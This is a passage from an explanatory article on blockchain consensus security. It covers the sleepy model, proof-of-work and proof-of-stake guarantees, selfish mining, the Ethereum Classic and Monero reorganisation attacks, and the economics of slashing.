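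Their protocol adapts HotStuff, a voting protocol similar to PBFT, to count stake. Changing the list safely is hard because participants with different lists would accept different votes as valid. The protocol therefore runs in periods called epochs, each with a fixed set of voters who confirm one batch of blocks (groups of transactions). The transactions in the batch determine the stakes for the next epoch, which take effect only once the whole batch is confirmed. By then, the old voters may have approved further blocks because they could not yet know that the epoch was over. Those blocks stay on record to show that the voters followed the protocol, but their transactions do not count, and the next voters can include those transactions again.

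Whether attackers always hold less than a third of the stake depends on which payments the protocol confirms. Suppose an attacker, A, and three honest participants, B, C and D, have one coin each. In each of four rounds, A pays a coin to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A, so every complete round leaves everyone with one coin. If delays hold back some of the payments, and the protocol confirms none from A, one from B, two from C and three from D, A ends up with all four coins.

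Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that under partial synchrony, no protocol based on stake or similar resources can prevent this kind of outcome by itself. Their guarantee holds if honest participants wait for the network to confirm earlier payments before making any that depend on them, and if the unconfirmed honest payments would not take the attacker over the bound.

Requiring all honest participants to stay online is a strong assumption, since honest people switch off their machines. A designer who cannot make that assumption has to rely on messages arriving on time instead.

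### The sleepy model

Pass and Shi's sleepy model is the standard model for studying absence in a synchronous network. It has a fixed list of participants, each with a known public key. An honest participant is either awake and following the protocol, or asleep and doing nothing. It can fall asleep without warning, and when it wakes it receives the messages it missed. The attacker decides which honest participants sleep and when. The fault bound applies only to the participants who are awake, so with a bound of one half, fewer than half of them may be Byzantine at any time.

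Suppose the list has 1,000 keys, and 40 belong to Byzantine participants. If 60 honest participants are awake, the Byzantine participants make up 40% of the 100 awake, which is within the bound. If 25 of the honest participants then fall asleep, the 40 Byzantine participants outnumber the 35 honest ones still awake. The bound no longer holds, although the Byzantine participants still have only 4% of the keys.

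Protocols in the sleepy model can tolerate any Byzantine minority of the participants who are awake, which matches the one-half bound for fixed groups with synchrony and signatures. The fastest protocols cannot tolerate every such minority. *Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* (Efron, Neu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the bounds for two tasks. In broadcast, a leader sends a value, and everyone must settle on the same one, which must be the leader's if the leader is honest. In agreement, each participant starts with its own value, as in the earlier examples. The round counts below apply to broadcast when the leader is honest, and to agreement when all the honest participants start with the same value. Otherwise the protocol may take longer, but it must still be correct.

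| Task | Rounds | Bound if all honest participants stay awake | Bound if they may sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 2 | 1/2 | about 0.382 |
| Broadcast | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agreement | 1 | 1/3 | about 0.293 |
| Agreement | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The lower bounds are exactly 1 − 1/φ, where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618), and 1 − 1/√2. In both cases, one more round restores the bound to one half.

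The figure for broadcast comes from uncertainty about how many participants are awake. In the first round the leader sends its value, and in the second everyone reports what they received. Suppose the protocol is meant to tolerate any Byzantine fraction below 45%, and a participant, Alice, receives 100 reports. Even if the leader is honest, 44 of the reports may come from Byzantine participants who falsely claim they received nothing. To finish in two rounds, Alice must therefore accept the leader's value when only 56 reports support it. If she knows that exactly 100 participants are awake, this is safe, because at most 44 can support a different value.

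If Alice does not know the number, a Byzantine leader could also explain the reports she received. The leader may have sent its value to only 56 of 100 honest participants. All 100 of her reports would then be honest, and the Byzantine participants would have sent theirs to everyone but her. There could be 81 Byzantine participants, just under 45% of 181. They can all report that the leader sent a different value, and show the leader's signature on it. The other participants then see 56 reports for Alice's value and 81 for the other one, so they cannot tell which value she chose.

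With a bound of 38%, Alice needs 63 of the 100 reports, and at most 61 Byzantine participants can be hiding from her, so the value she chose has more support. In general, if the bound is ρ and she receives *m* reports, she must be willing to decide on about (1 − ρ)*m* of them, while up to about ρ*m*/(1 − ρ) may be hidden. The first number must be at least as large as the second, which gives

ρ ≤ (1 − ρ)²,

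and this holds up to about 0.382.

The bound for one-round agreement is lower because Byzantine participants can also send different votes to different participants. It stays at 0.293 even if the same participants are awake throughout, as long as nobody knows how many there are. Two-round broadcast still achieves a bound of one half in that case. Participants announce themselves in the first round and pass on each other's announcements in the second, and a report counts only if a majority passed on its sender's announcement.

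### Attackers who come and go

In the original sleepy model, Byzantine participants never sleep. Later versions let their number grow but not shrink, because they assume that an attacker who takes over a participant also gets its private key and can keep signing in its name. This is a demanding assumption for a system that runs for years. If an attacker takes over ten new participants every month and abandons the previous ten, after a year the awake honest participants must outnumber 120 compromised participants, although only ten of those are active at a time. In Bitcoin, by contrast, an attacker who switches off their mining hardware loses influence over new blocks.

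*Fully Fluctuating Sleepy Consensus from Minimal Assumptions* (Nieto, Efron and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that lets attackers come and go as well. It assumes that participants who join an attack follow the attacker's instructions but don't hand over their keys, which is plausible if the keys also control their money. The attacker then cannot sign for participants who are asleep, but can still have them sign messages for future rounds before they go to sleep.

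An earlier protocol by Efron, Neu and Pitassi exposed these old messages with verifiable delay functions, calculations that must run step by step and should take everyone about the same time. This works only if attackers don't have much faster hardware. Nieto and colleagues use random challenges instead. Alice sends Carol a new random number to sign. Carol could not have signed it in advance, so her signature shows that she is awake.

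But Bob cannot tell from the signature whether Alice chose the number just now or arranged it with Carol long ago, so he may ignore a vote from Carol that Alice counts. To prevent this, Bob sends Alice a random number of his own, and she passes it to Carol along with hers. If Carol signs both, Alice can forward a signature that also convinces Bob.

The full procedure, called graded wakeness, extends this idea to everyone. All the participants send out random numbers and forward the ones they receive for two rounds, and then they sign all the numbers that have reached them. Each participant uses the signatures to make three lists of who is awake:

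- The strict list contains those who signed every number the participant had received by the second round.
- The middle list contains those who signed every number it had received by the first round.
- The loose list contains those who signed the participant's own number.

Bob forwarded every number he had by the first round, so Alice had them all by the second. Everyone on Alice's strict list therefore signed all of those numbers, which puts them on Bob's middle list too. For the same reason, everyone on Bob's middle list is on Alice's loose list.

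This lets participants rely on majorities even though their lists differ. Suppose 55 people on Alice's strict list voted for a value, and 100 people on her loose list voted at all. Bob's middle list includes those 55 supporters and at most 100 voters in total, so Alice knows that he sees a majority as well. (The protocol disregards people who vote for two values.)

The bound now covers a short period instead of the system's whole history. For each round r, the honest participants awake from round r − 13 to round r + 13 must outnumber the Byzantine participants awake at any time from round r to round r + 13. Nieto and colleagues set out to show that such a protocol is possible and leave reducing its delays and number of messages to later work.

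Byzantine participants can also become honest again. Such a participant may have already signed votes for rounds in which it is now honest, so it would appear to vote twice. To prevent this, participants sign their votes together with the new random numbers, which the old votes lack. The protocol chooses leaders by a random draw, and an attacker can learn the future draws of every participant it has controlled. Progress therefore also assumes enough rounds of leader selection in which the attacker does not yet know at least one honest participant's draw.

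All these sleepy protocols assume a fixed list of public keys, and their fault bounds are stated in numbers of keys. One computer that holds 60 of the keys can answer the challenges for all 60, so the sleepy model handles absent participants but not Sybil attacks.

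## Proof of work: counting computation instead of identities

Bitcoin works in the fully permissionless setting, where participants know nothing about who else is active. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) achieved this by replacing signed votes with hash puzzles of the kind Douceur had considered as a test of identities. Whoever solves the current puzzle adds the next entry to the ledger, and the odds of solving it depend only on computing power.

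### From puzzle to ledger

Participants called miners gather pending transactions into a block. Each block has a short header containing the hash of the previous block, a hash that summarises the transactions, and a number, called a nonce, that the miner can set freely. The miner hashes the header and checks whether the result, read as a number, is below a target. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again.

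Every try has the same tiny chance of success, so a miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of the network's computing power. Bitcoin produces about 144 blocks a day, and a machine with 1% of the power finds 1.44 on average. If its owner presents it as a thousand miners, each makes a thousandth of the tries and finds a block about once every two years, but together they still find 1.44 a day. The protocol never counts miners, so extra identities don't increase the owner's share of blocks. Each header includes the hash of the previous block, so nobody can solve puzzles far in advance.

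The target has to change as miners come and go. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, Bitcoin's software compares the time those blocks took with the intended ten minutes each and makes the puzzle proportionally harder or easier. The calculation uses only the timestamps in the chain, so it needs no list of miners. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026) reported a 5.92% rise in difficulty in October 2026, which means the preceding blocks had arrived about every 9 minutes and 26 seconds. The network was then making more than 10²¹ tries a second, or roughly 6 × 10²³ for each block.

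Two miners sometimes find a block at about the same time, both building on the same predecessor. The other miners each work on whichever block they received first. As soon as someone extends one of the two, everyone switches to the longer chain, which is called a reorganisation. The losing block becomes an orphan, its miner gets no reward, and its transactions go back to waiting. The "longest" chain is the one that took the most work, because otherwise an attacker could build a long chain out of very easy puzzles. Someone who has been offline for a month can rejoin by downloading the competing chains and applying the same rule.

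### The new bound

The abstract of *Bitcoin* states that participants who are not cooperating to attack the network must control a majority of the computing power. More exactly, honest miners must hold more than half of the hashing power at all times, and their blocks must spread quickly compared with the time it takes to find a block.

Honest participants must hold a majority of the computing power at all times, because an attacker who gains a majority even temporarily can replace recent blocks. An attacker with 60% of the power finds six blocks for every four the others find, so it gains two blocks every 100 minutes. If it starts six blocks behind, it catches up in about five hours.

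Speed matters because honest miners waste work while a new block is on its way to them. Suppose they find blocks at a rate *h*, and each block takes up to a time Δ to reach everyone. In the worst case, everything they find during that time becomes an orphan, and their chain grows by only one block in every 1/*h* + Δ. An attacker who coordinates its own machines wastes nothing. The honest chain therefore stays ahead only if the attacker finds blocks at a rate below

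*h* / (1 + *h*Δ).

If miners find a block every ten minutes and the delay Δ is ten seconds, the attacker needs about 49.8% of the computing power, so the bound is still practically a half. If miners found a block every ten seconds with the same delay, 38% would be enough.

An attacker cannot gain hashing power by forging identities, but can use them to interfere with messages. Suppose an attacker with 40% of the power uses an eclipse attack to isolate miners who have another 25%. The remaining honest miners have only 35%, so the attacker can mine blocks faster than they can. If the network itself splits in two, each half keeps extending its own chain, and when they reconnect, one half loses the blocks it mined during the split. Bitcoin keeps adding blocks even when most miners are absent, so by the impossibility result for partially synchronous networks, it cannot also be safe against unlimited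 delays.

### The catch-up calculation

Bitcoin has no point at which a payment becomes final. The risk that an attacker will undo a payment falls as more blocks follow it, and Nakamoto calculated how fast.

An attacker pays a seller and secretly starts a competing chain in which that payment never happened. The seller waits until *z* further blocks have followed the one containing the payment, then hands over the goods. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power and *p* the honest share. If the attacker is *d* blocks behind, its chance of ever catching up is (*q*/*p*)^*d* when *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. Each additional block the attacker is behind divides this chance by 9 if it has 10% of the power, but by only 2.33 if it has 30%.

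The attacker has also been mining while the seller waited. In the time it takes honest miners to find *z* blocks, it finds λ = *zq*/*p* on average. Nakamoto treated the actual number, *k*, as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counting rare independent events, and combined the chances:

P = 1 − Σ (λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!) · (1 − (q/p)^(z − k)), with k running from 0 to z.

If an attacker has 10% of the power and the seller waits for five further blocks, the attacker finds an average of λ = 0.56 blocks in that time. Most likely it has found none, and its chance of catching up from five blocks behind is then 1 in 59,049. The total risk that it catches up is 0.09%, and about four-fifths of that comes from the unusual cases in which it has already found three or more blocks. An attacker with 30% of the power finds about ten blocks while the honest miners find 24, and the seller has to wait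 for all 24 to bring the risk below 0.1%.

These figures are slightly too optimistic, because they assume that the honest blocks take exactly the average time. When they happen to be slow, the attacker has longer to work. Allowing for this gives the exact numbers:

| Attacker's share of the power | Further blocks for a risk below 0.1% (Nakamoto) | Exact number | Average wait for the exact number |
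|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 | 1 hour |
| 20% | 11 | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 32 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 40% | 89 | 133 | 22 hours 10 minutes |

Both versions describe a single attempt in which the attacker's chain starts level with the honest chain. An attacker who mines in secret all the time can wait until they happen to be ahead before making the payment, and can try again after every failure.

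### What the proofs cover

Nakamoto considered only one attack strategy. *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* (Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos, 2024; journal version of work first presented in 2015) proves consistency and liveness against every strategy available to an attacker with less than half of the hashing power. The chance that two honest participants disagree about a block shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks on top of it. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random and assumes a fixed number of participants, a puzzle of fixed difficulty, and messages that arrive within each round.

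Pass, Seeman and shelat, in *Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks*, relaxed the assumptions about timing and membership. In their model, new participants can join, and an adaptive adversary can delay any message up to a limit Δ. The protocol still works if the puzzle is hard enough for that limit. The limit is essential despite the word "asynchronous" in the title, and they describe a simple attack that succeeds without it.

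Both of these analyses left out the difficulty adjustment, which an open network needs to keep its blocks ten minutes apart. *Full Analysis of Nakamoto Consensus in Bounded-Delay Networks* analyzed adjustable difficulty together with delayed messages and participants who join and leave in response to what happens. Its guarantees require, among other conditions, that total computing power not change too abruptly.

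### Selfish mining

A miner with less than half of the network's computing power can take more than its share of the rewards. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) describes selfish mining, in which a miner keeps its new blocks secret so that the others waste effort on a chain that is already out of date.

Suppose a selfish miner has found one block and hidden it. If the others find the next block, the miner releases its own immediately, and the two blocks compete. If the miner finds the next block instead, it is two ahead. It then waits until the others find a block and releases both of its own, which orphans the others' block. With a longer lead, it releases its blocks gradually and keeps mining in secret.

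The outcome of these ties depends on γ, the fraction of the other miners' power that goes to the selfish miner's block. If the selfish miner has a share α of the total power, its long-run share of the blocks in the chain is

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

This exceeds α when α is greater than (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). If the selfish miner gets no help in ties, the threshold is one third, so with 30% of the power it would end up with 27% of the blocks, and with 40% it would get 48%. If half of the other miners help it, the threshold falls to a quarter, and if all of them do, selfish mining is profitable at any size.

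Because Bitcoin miners work on whichever block they receive first, a selfish miner with very fast connections could bring γ close to 1. Eyal and Sirer therefore proposed that miners choose at random between tied blocks. This would fix γ at one half and raise the guaranteed threshold from zero to a quarter, but Bitcoin has kept its original rule.

A selfish miner profits only after the network lowers the puzzle's difficulty to compensate for orphaned blocks, which takes up to two weeks in Bitcoin. Until then, the miner finds blocks at the same rate as before and loses some of them in ties.

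An honest majority secures agreement but not a fair division of blocks. Agreement requires the honest miners' chain to grow faster than any chain the attacker can build alone. A fair division also requires honest blocks to stay in the chain, and each of the attacker's blocks can displace one. Suppose the attacker finds 40 blocks, the honest miners find 60, and the attacker wins every tie. The attacker's 40 blocks can displace 40 honest ones, leaving a chain of 60 blocks, two-thirds of them the attacker's. Everyone still agrees on that chain, and its 20 honest blocks let waiting transactions in, though more slowly. In general, an attacker with a fraction α of the computing power can get up to α/(1 − α) of the blocks in the chain, which is one half when α is one third.

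A protocol that treats blocks as votes therefore loses its honest majority once an attacker has one third of the computing power. Garay and colleagues restored the one-half bound by having miners try two puzzles with each hash, one for blocks and one for votes. Any honest block can include votes that the attacker kept out of earlier blocks, so displacing honest blocks only delays the votes.

The unfair division can also weaken the honest majority. *On the Preliminary Investigation of Selfish Mining Strategy with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2018) points out that honest miners who earn less may shut down or join the selfish miner, and either choice increases the selfish miner's share.

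### Attacks on smaller currencies

The usual way to profit from a reorganisation is to deposit coins at an exchange, trade them for another currency, withdraw it, and then release a longer chain in which the deposit never took place. According to CoinDesk's *Reorg attacks*, someone did this to Ethereum Classic in August 2020 with a reorganisation of more than 3,000 blocks and stole over 800,000 coins, worth about $5.6 million. At 13 seconds a block, that undid about 11 hours of history. Another reorganisation, 4,000 blocks long, followed within five days. Waiting for more confirmations offers little protection against an attacker who holds a majority of the computing power for that long.

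Ethereum Classic was vulnerable because it used much the same puzzle as Ethereum, which was far larger at the time. A small fraction of Ethereum's miners would have been a majority on Ethereum Classic, and an attacker could rent their machines for a few hours. The Defiant's *What Is a 51% Attack in Crypto* cites an MIT count of more than 40 reorganisations at least six blocks deep in 2019 and 2020, on currencies such as Bitcoin Gold and Vertcoin.

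In August 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic began a campaign against Monero, a currency designed for privacy. It paid miners bonuses to join, and announced that it had taken over 51% of the network. Halborn's *Explained* describes a reorganisation of six blocks that month and about 60 orphaned blocks. A deeper reorganisation on 14 September replaced 18 blocks, or 36 minutes of history, according to FXStreet's *Monero suffers deepest-ever blockchain reorganization, invalidating 118 transactions* (2025).

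Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, found that Qubic never held a majority for as long as a day, although FXStreet repeated Qubic's claim that it had one. They identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data, records that Monero users had collected on Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic later disclosed. Qubic's share averaged 23.38% and exceeded 50% only in a few separate hours. Over more than two months of attempts, this minority share with occasional surges was enough to cause reorganisations much deeper than Monero's usual one-block forks.

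The campaign did not pay in Monero's own currency. In the ten periods when Qubic was most clearly withholding blocks, it had 28.33% of the mining power, and other miners almost never built on its blocks in a tie. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts a 24.56% share of the chain under those conditions, and Qubic got 25.75%. Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so Qubic recovered some of its losses in the quieter intervals that followed. Lee and Kim calculate that it still ended up with 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than honest mining would have brought. Qubic also made mistakes. In one period it had 38% of the power, well above the one-third threshold, but got only 28% of the chain, partly because its machines were competing with each other for the same place in it.

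Monero users tried to disrupt the strategy by reconstructing Qubic's secret blocks from its network traffic and publishing them early. Qubic responded by encrypting this traffic, and then left the transactions out of its internal messages so that nobody else could complete the blocks. Its motives may have had little to do with mining income, since the campaign attracted much attention. If Qubic aimed to damage Monero or raise the value of its own currency, there is no sign of lasting success in the prices. Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero's price fell by 1.0% and Qubic's by 43.2%.

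### Is a mining pool one entity or many?

A small miner might wait years to find a block, so most join a pool. The pool's operator chooses the transactions, builds a template for the next block and sends members puzzle-solving jobs. Members return near-solutions as evidence of their work, and the operator divides the rewards in proportion to that work.

By mid-2026, D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* counted 23 identified pools. The largest had found 27.1% of the past month's blocks, and three pools together had found more than half. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c.me, 2025) reports April 2025 shares of 30% for Foundry, 19% for AntPool, 14.5% for ViaBTC, 10% for F2Pool and 5% for MARA Pool.

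Pools usually sign their blocks with a name, but one operator may use several names. b10c.me's *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024) compared the jobs that different pools sent their members and found nearly identical templates. b10c.me's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* reports stronger evidence. In one incident, AntPool, Binance Pool and Poolin all sent out invalid jobs claiming exactly 0.13165133 bitcoin too much, and independent operators would be unlikely to make the same error to eight decimal places. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists ten pools that appear to pass on AntPool's jobs under their own names, and estimates that the whole group has over a third of the network's computing power. By this count, AntPool's group and Foundry together controlled 60% to 70% of that power in the two years to April 2025, and six template producers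 found more than 95% of the blocks.

The extra names don't affect the protocol, but they mislead anyone judging whether the honest-majority condition holds, because that depends on how many separate entities direct the work.

A pool is arguably many entities, because its members own the machines and can move them to a competitor within minutes. Their hardware loses value if an attack destroys confidence in the currency, so they have reason to leave, which restrains an operator who plans a long and visible attack. But members see little of what their work is for, and a reorganisation of six blocks can be over before they notice. According to b10c.me, a pool with 40% of the computing power has about an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks, and AntPool's group was about that size in early 2024.

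Spark's *Chain Reorganization Protection* recounts how a database fault split Bitcoin's network in March 2013, and mining pools coordinated to abandon 24 blocks. This repaired the ledger, but it meant that a few pool operators could decide which chain would survive on behalf of thousands of miners. For attacks lasting hours, a pool and any others that relay its jobs are therefore best counted as one entity. Pools whose members build their own block templates, such as Ocean, are an exception, but Ocean had less than 1% of the mining power in April 2025.

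Even when a pool's share is known, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether the pool is honest. On 23 March 2026, Foundry found seven blocks in a row and displaced two that AntPool and ViaBTC had already published. In the discussion b10c (2026) started with *Two block reorg at height 941880*, Zawy12 argued that this was effectively selfish mining. Most of the network had not seen Foundry's first two blocks until its third arrived and made its chain the longest.

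b10c thought an ordinary explanation more likely. Bitcoin nodes store a tied block that arrives late but do not pass it on, so Foundry's blocks would have spread poorly even if it had released them at once. A test with four nodes reproduced this behaviour. Foundry had also worked on each of its rivals' blocks for about a second before returning to its own, as a pool naturally would if it found its block slightly late. Staying with its own block is then the better choice, because the chance of finding the next one is the same and success brings two rewards instead of one. One monitoring node did hear of Foundry's first block within three seconds of AntPool's, although from only 36 peers, compared with 9,914 for AntPool's. A run of seven is not suspicious either, since a pool with 30% of the power can expect about eight a year.

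The early announcement is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep that block secret, but Foundry may still have withheld its second block, which the monitoring nodes saw only when the third came out. Zawy12 objected that a pool could produce the same pattern on purpose by delaying new jobs to its members, and that outsiders could not tell whether the delay was deliberate. However, Zawy12 also estimated that Foundry had about 33% of the mining power and little help from other miners, so selfish mining would at best have broken even.

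## Proof of stake: counting locked money instead of identities

A protocol can read who owns coins from the ledger, but it cannot determine how much mining hardware anyone has, because the ledger does not record it. In a proof-of-stake protocol, owners who want to take part lock up some of their coins as stake, and their influence is proportional to the amount. The ledger then contains a list of the keys that may take part, with a weight for each. Anyone can join the list by buying coins and locking them up, and the weights change as stake changes hands.

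### Votes by weight

Suppose the participants have locked up 3,000 coins in total, and Alice owns 300 of them. If she keeps them under one key, that key has 10% of the voting weight. If she splits them evenly among a hundred keys, each has 0.1%, and together they still have 10%.

A voting protocol can therefore count coins instead of counting members as PBFT does. A decision needs votes from keys holding more than two-thirds of the stake, here at least 2,001 coins, so any two decisions have at least 1,002 coins' votes in common. Attackers with less than a third of the stake have at most 999 coins, so some of the shared votes are honest, as in PBFT. This restores the one-third bound as a limit on the attackers' share of the stake, so 900 attackers with one coin each stay within the bound, but a single attacker with 1,000 coins violates it.

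### Chains and votes

Chain-based designs, such as Ouroboros and Snow White, keep Bitcoin's longest-chain rule but replace the puzzle with a lottery weighted by stake. The lottery determines who may add a block in each short time slot, so an owner with 10% of the stake wins about 10% of the slots. The chain keeps growing even if half of the owners go offline. But messages must arrive on time, honest owners must hold a majority of the active stake, and a payment becomes safe only gradually.

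Voting-based designs such as Algorand use voting like PBFT's but weight each vote by stake. An approved block is final immediately, even if messages are late, but the network stops if too many stake owners go offline.

Voting by weight requires knowing the total weight, which proof of work does not provide. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point to a formal result that proof-of-work protocols cannot use this kind of vote, which is why these protocols generally use the longest chain instead.

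Ethereum, which moved from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022, combines the two designs. Its validators, who lock up the currency ether (ETH) to participate, extend a chain that keeps growing even when many of them are absent. A separate voting procedure, Casper, makes blocks final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have approved them.

### Signing both sides of a fork

A miner working on two competing chains has to divide its computing power between them, but signing takes almost no computing power, so a validator can support both chains and collect the reward whichever one wins. If many validators do this, forks may never resolve.

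Two conflicting signatures under the same key are proof of misconduct. Many protocols respond with slashing, which confiscates some or all of the offender's stake once anyone submits the evidence. On Ethereum, a validator loses a small part of its stake if it is the only one to double-sign. The penalty rises with the total stake held by validators that offend around the same time, and reaches the full stake if a third of all validators do it together.

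As in a fixed group, two conflicting decisions in the same round expose everyone who signed both. In the 3,000-coin example, these signers own at least 1,002 coins, or more than a third of the stake. Researchers call this property accountable safety. It does not depend on the fault bound. Attackers with 60% of the stake can cause a conflict, but not without exposing the owners of at least a third. Decisions in different rounds need additional rules, because an honest voter may have a good reason to change its vote between rounds. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that their stake-based version of HotStuff has this property even though its list of voters changes. Because chain-based designs allow for absent participants, they cannot have it against attackers with half of the stake.

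A missing vote leaves no comparable evidence, since it may only be late. When blocks stop becoming final, Ethereum therefore drains the stake of validators who seem absent. If validators with 40% of the stake disappear, the remaining 60% fall short of the two-thirds needed to finalise blocks. Once the absent stake has shrunk from 40 units to 30, the active 60 are two-thirds of the total and can finalise blocks again. This "inactivity leak" is based on the assumption that silent validators are absent. If the network split in half for long enough, each side would drain the other's stake on its own copy of the ledger, and the two sides would eventually finalise conflicting blocks.

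### Rewriting the past with old keys

Slashing works only while the offender still has stake to lose. Suppose a few early owners hold all the stake in January and have sold it all by June. Their old keys no longer control any coins, so they may sell the keys cheaply too. An attacker who buys the keys can mount a long-range attack by signing a second history, starting in January, in which the owners sold their coins to the attacker. This takes only signatures, whereas in Bitcoin it would take months of computation. Anyone who joins the network in June receives two validly signed histories.

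Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that every proof-of-stake protocol is vulnerable to such attacks if it uses only cryptography that is quick to compute and gives the same result whenever someone computes it. Ordinary signatures and hash functions are of this kind. The proof compares three situations:

1. The original owners sell all their coins to group A, and the network confirms the sales.
2. The original owners sell all their coins to group B instead, and the network confirms those sales.
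3. The original owners sell to group A, as in the first situation. After the network confirms the sales, they join group B and produce, all at once, every message that participants would have sent in the second situation.

A newcomer in the third situation holds the messages from both of the others. It cannot accept both sets of sales, because they spend the same coins. Whatever rule it uses, it must reject one of the two sets at least half the time. If that set belongs to group B, the same proof works with the two groups swapped. If the protocol otherwise fails with probability ε, the newcomer therefore rejects the true history with probability at least ½ − ε, so no such protocol can keep its overall failure rate below a quarter.

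The attackers in this proof start with no stake and never receive any from honest owners. Everyone is always online and messages arrive promptly. Nobody needs a second identity, so Sybil protection does not help. Participants who were online all along could rely on which messages arrived first, but newcomers receive all the messages at once.

Protocols have three main defences:

- **Checkpoints.** A newcomer asks someone who has been following the network which recent block to treat as settled, and ignores any history that conflicts with it. The block must be recent enough that the validators who signed after it still have stake to lose. This assumes that the newcomer can find an honest source outside the protocol.
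- **Key erasure.** Participants sign with short-lived keys and destroy each one after use, so that nothing remains to sell. Nobody can check that they really did, and an owner who plans to leave has a reason to keep a copy.
- **External clocks.** Verifiable delay functions make a history take real time to produce, provided the attacker's hardware is not much faster than everyone else's. A network can also record hashes of its blocks in Bitcoin, which shows which history existed first as long as Bitcoin itself is secure.

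### The cost of renting a majority

The economist Eric Budish argued that attacks on cryptocurrencies are cheap if the attacker faces no consequences afterwards. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) restates the argument to cover both proof of work and proof of stake.

Let *c* be the cost of supplying one unit of the resource for an hour. For mining hardware, this is interest on the purchase price plus electricity. For stake, it is the interest an owner gives up by locking coins away. Let *d* be the total reward that the network pays per hour. Since anyone can enter or leave, participants keep joining until the last one only breaks even, which happens when the number of units *N* satisfies *Nc* = *d*. If an attacker needs *A* times as many units as the network already has, and holds them for *T* hours, the attack costs

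*A* × *N* × *c* × *T* = *AdT*.

The cost of an attack depends on what the network pays out while the attack lasts. The value of the hardware or coins hardly matters, because the attacker can sell them afterwards.

According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), active Ethereum validators held 43.8 million ETH at the end of September and earned 2.63% a year, or about 1.15 million ETH. An outsider who wants a third of the resulting total has to add half as much as is already there, so *A* is ½, or 21.9 million ETH. At October's price of about $2,356, those coins are worth $51.6 billion, but a month's interest on them at 2.63% a year is only about $113 million.

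If holding costs were the only deterrent, payments to validators would have to grow in proportion to the amount an attacker could steal. To make a month-long attack that could steal $1 billion unprofitable, Ethereum would have to pay its validators $2 billion every month, nearly nine times what it actually pays, whether or not anyone attacked.

In practice, an outsider could not buy and lock up that many coins quickly, because the purchases would raise the price and new validators faced a queue of more than 40 days in mid-2026. The calculation still matters for anyone who can borrow stake or already votes with other people's stake.

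### Punishing only the attacker

The alternative is to make the attacker lose the resource itself. The usual argument for Bitcoin is that a successful attack would destroy confidence in the currency and so wipe out the attacker's future income. Budish and colleagues note that the evidence for this is weak. Monero's price, for example, barely moved during Qubic's campaign. Bitcoin's users could also switch to a different hash function, which would make the attacker's specialised machines worthless. Either outcome would hurt honest owners and miners as much as the attacker.

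A shared loss is a poor deterrent to bribery. If a price collapse is the only penalty, a small validator suffers it whether or not it takes the bribe, since its own vote hardly changes the outcome. A modest payment is therefore enough to buy that vote. Slashing takes away the stake of each validator that accepts, so the briber has to offer each one more than its stake is worth.

Budish and colleagues call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if every attack that creates conflicting histories costs the attacker a lot of money without harming honest holders. Whether this is possible depends on who is online and how late messages can arrive.

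If honest participants may be absent, targeted punishment is impossible against attackers with half of the resources, even when messages arrive on time. Suppose groups X and Y have equal resources. X secretly builds its own ledger, as it would if Y were offline, and publishes it later. Someone who arrives after that cannot tell which group was honest, so any rule that punishes X would also punish X if it were honest and Y were the attacker. This rules out targeted punishment in Bitcoin and in all the usual chain-based designs, including those that use stake.

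A protocol also cannot make an attack expensive if the attackers have a third of the resources and message delays have no known limit, even when everyone is online. Suppose there are three equal groups, X, Y and Z, and delays cut X off from Z. The attackers, group Y, vote for one history with X and a different one with Z. X and Z may not find out for a very long time, and Y can sell everything before they do. The protocol cannot make this attack expensive even if it is allowed to harm honest holders.

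If all honest stakeholders are online and message delays have a known limit, a protocol can target punishment at attackers who hold less than two-thirds of the stake. The protocol used to prove this has two delay limits. The first, perhaps a few seconds, applies in normal operation. The second, perhaps days or weeks, applies in emergencies and is long enough for honest participants to reach each other by any means, including outside the network. Blocks normally become final on the timescale of the first limit, and recovery from an attack takes time proportional to the second.

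Evidence identifying the attackers must reach honest participants before the attackers can withdraw their stake. The protocol builds on Tendermint, which has two stages of voting. Budish and colleagues found that with two stages the evidence may arrive too late, so they added a third. Honest participants, who may be a minority, must then agree on a new starting point for the ledger that excludes the attackers' stake. They do this with a variant of one of the signed protocols that tolerate any number of Byzantine participants.

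A protocol that keeps running against any attacker with less than one-third of the stake can punish attackers with up to two-thirds at best. Accepting weaker liveness raises this limit. If the protocol only has to keep running against attackers with less than 20% of the stake, it can punish attackers with up to 80%.

These results explain why Ethereum makes validators wait before they can withdraw, which gives evidence time to spread, and why its inactivity leak pushes them to stay online. This design makes the potential loss much larger. At a yield of 2.63%, the stake is worth about 38 years of payments, so slashing a third of it would cost the attackers more than 12 years of payments. However, the proof covers a protocol that resembles Ethereum's, not Ethereum's own voting rules.

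### Who votes with Ethereum's stake

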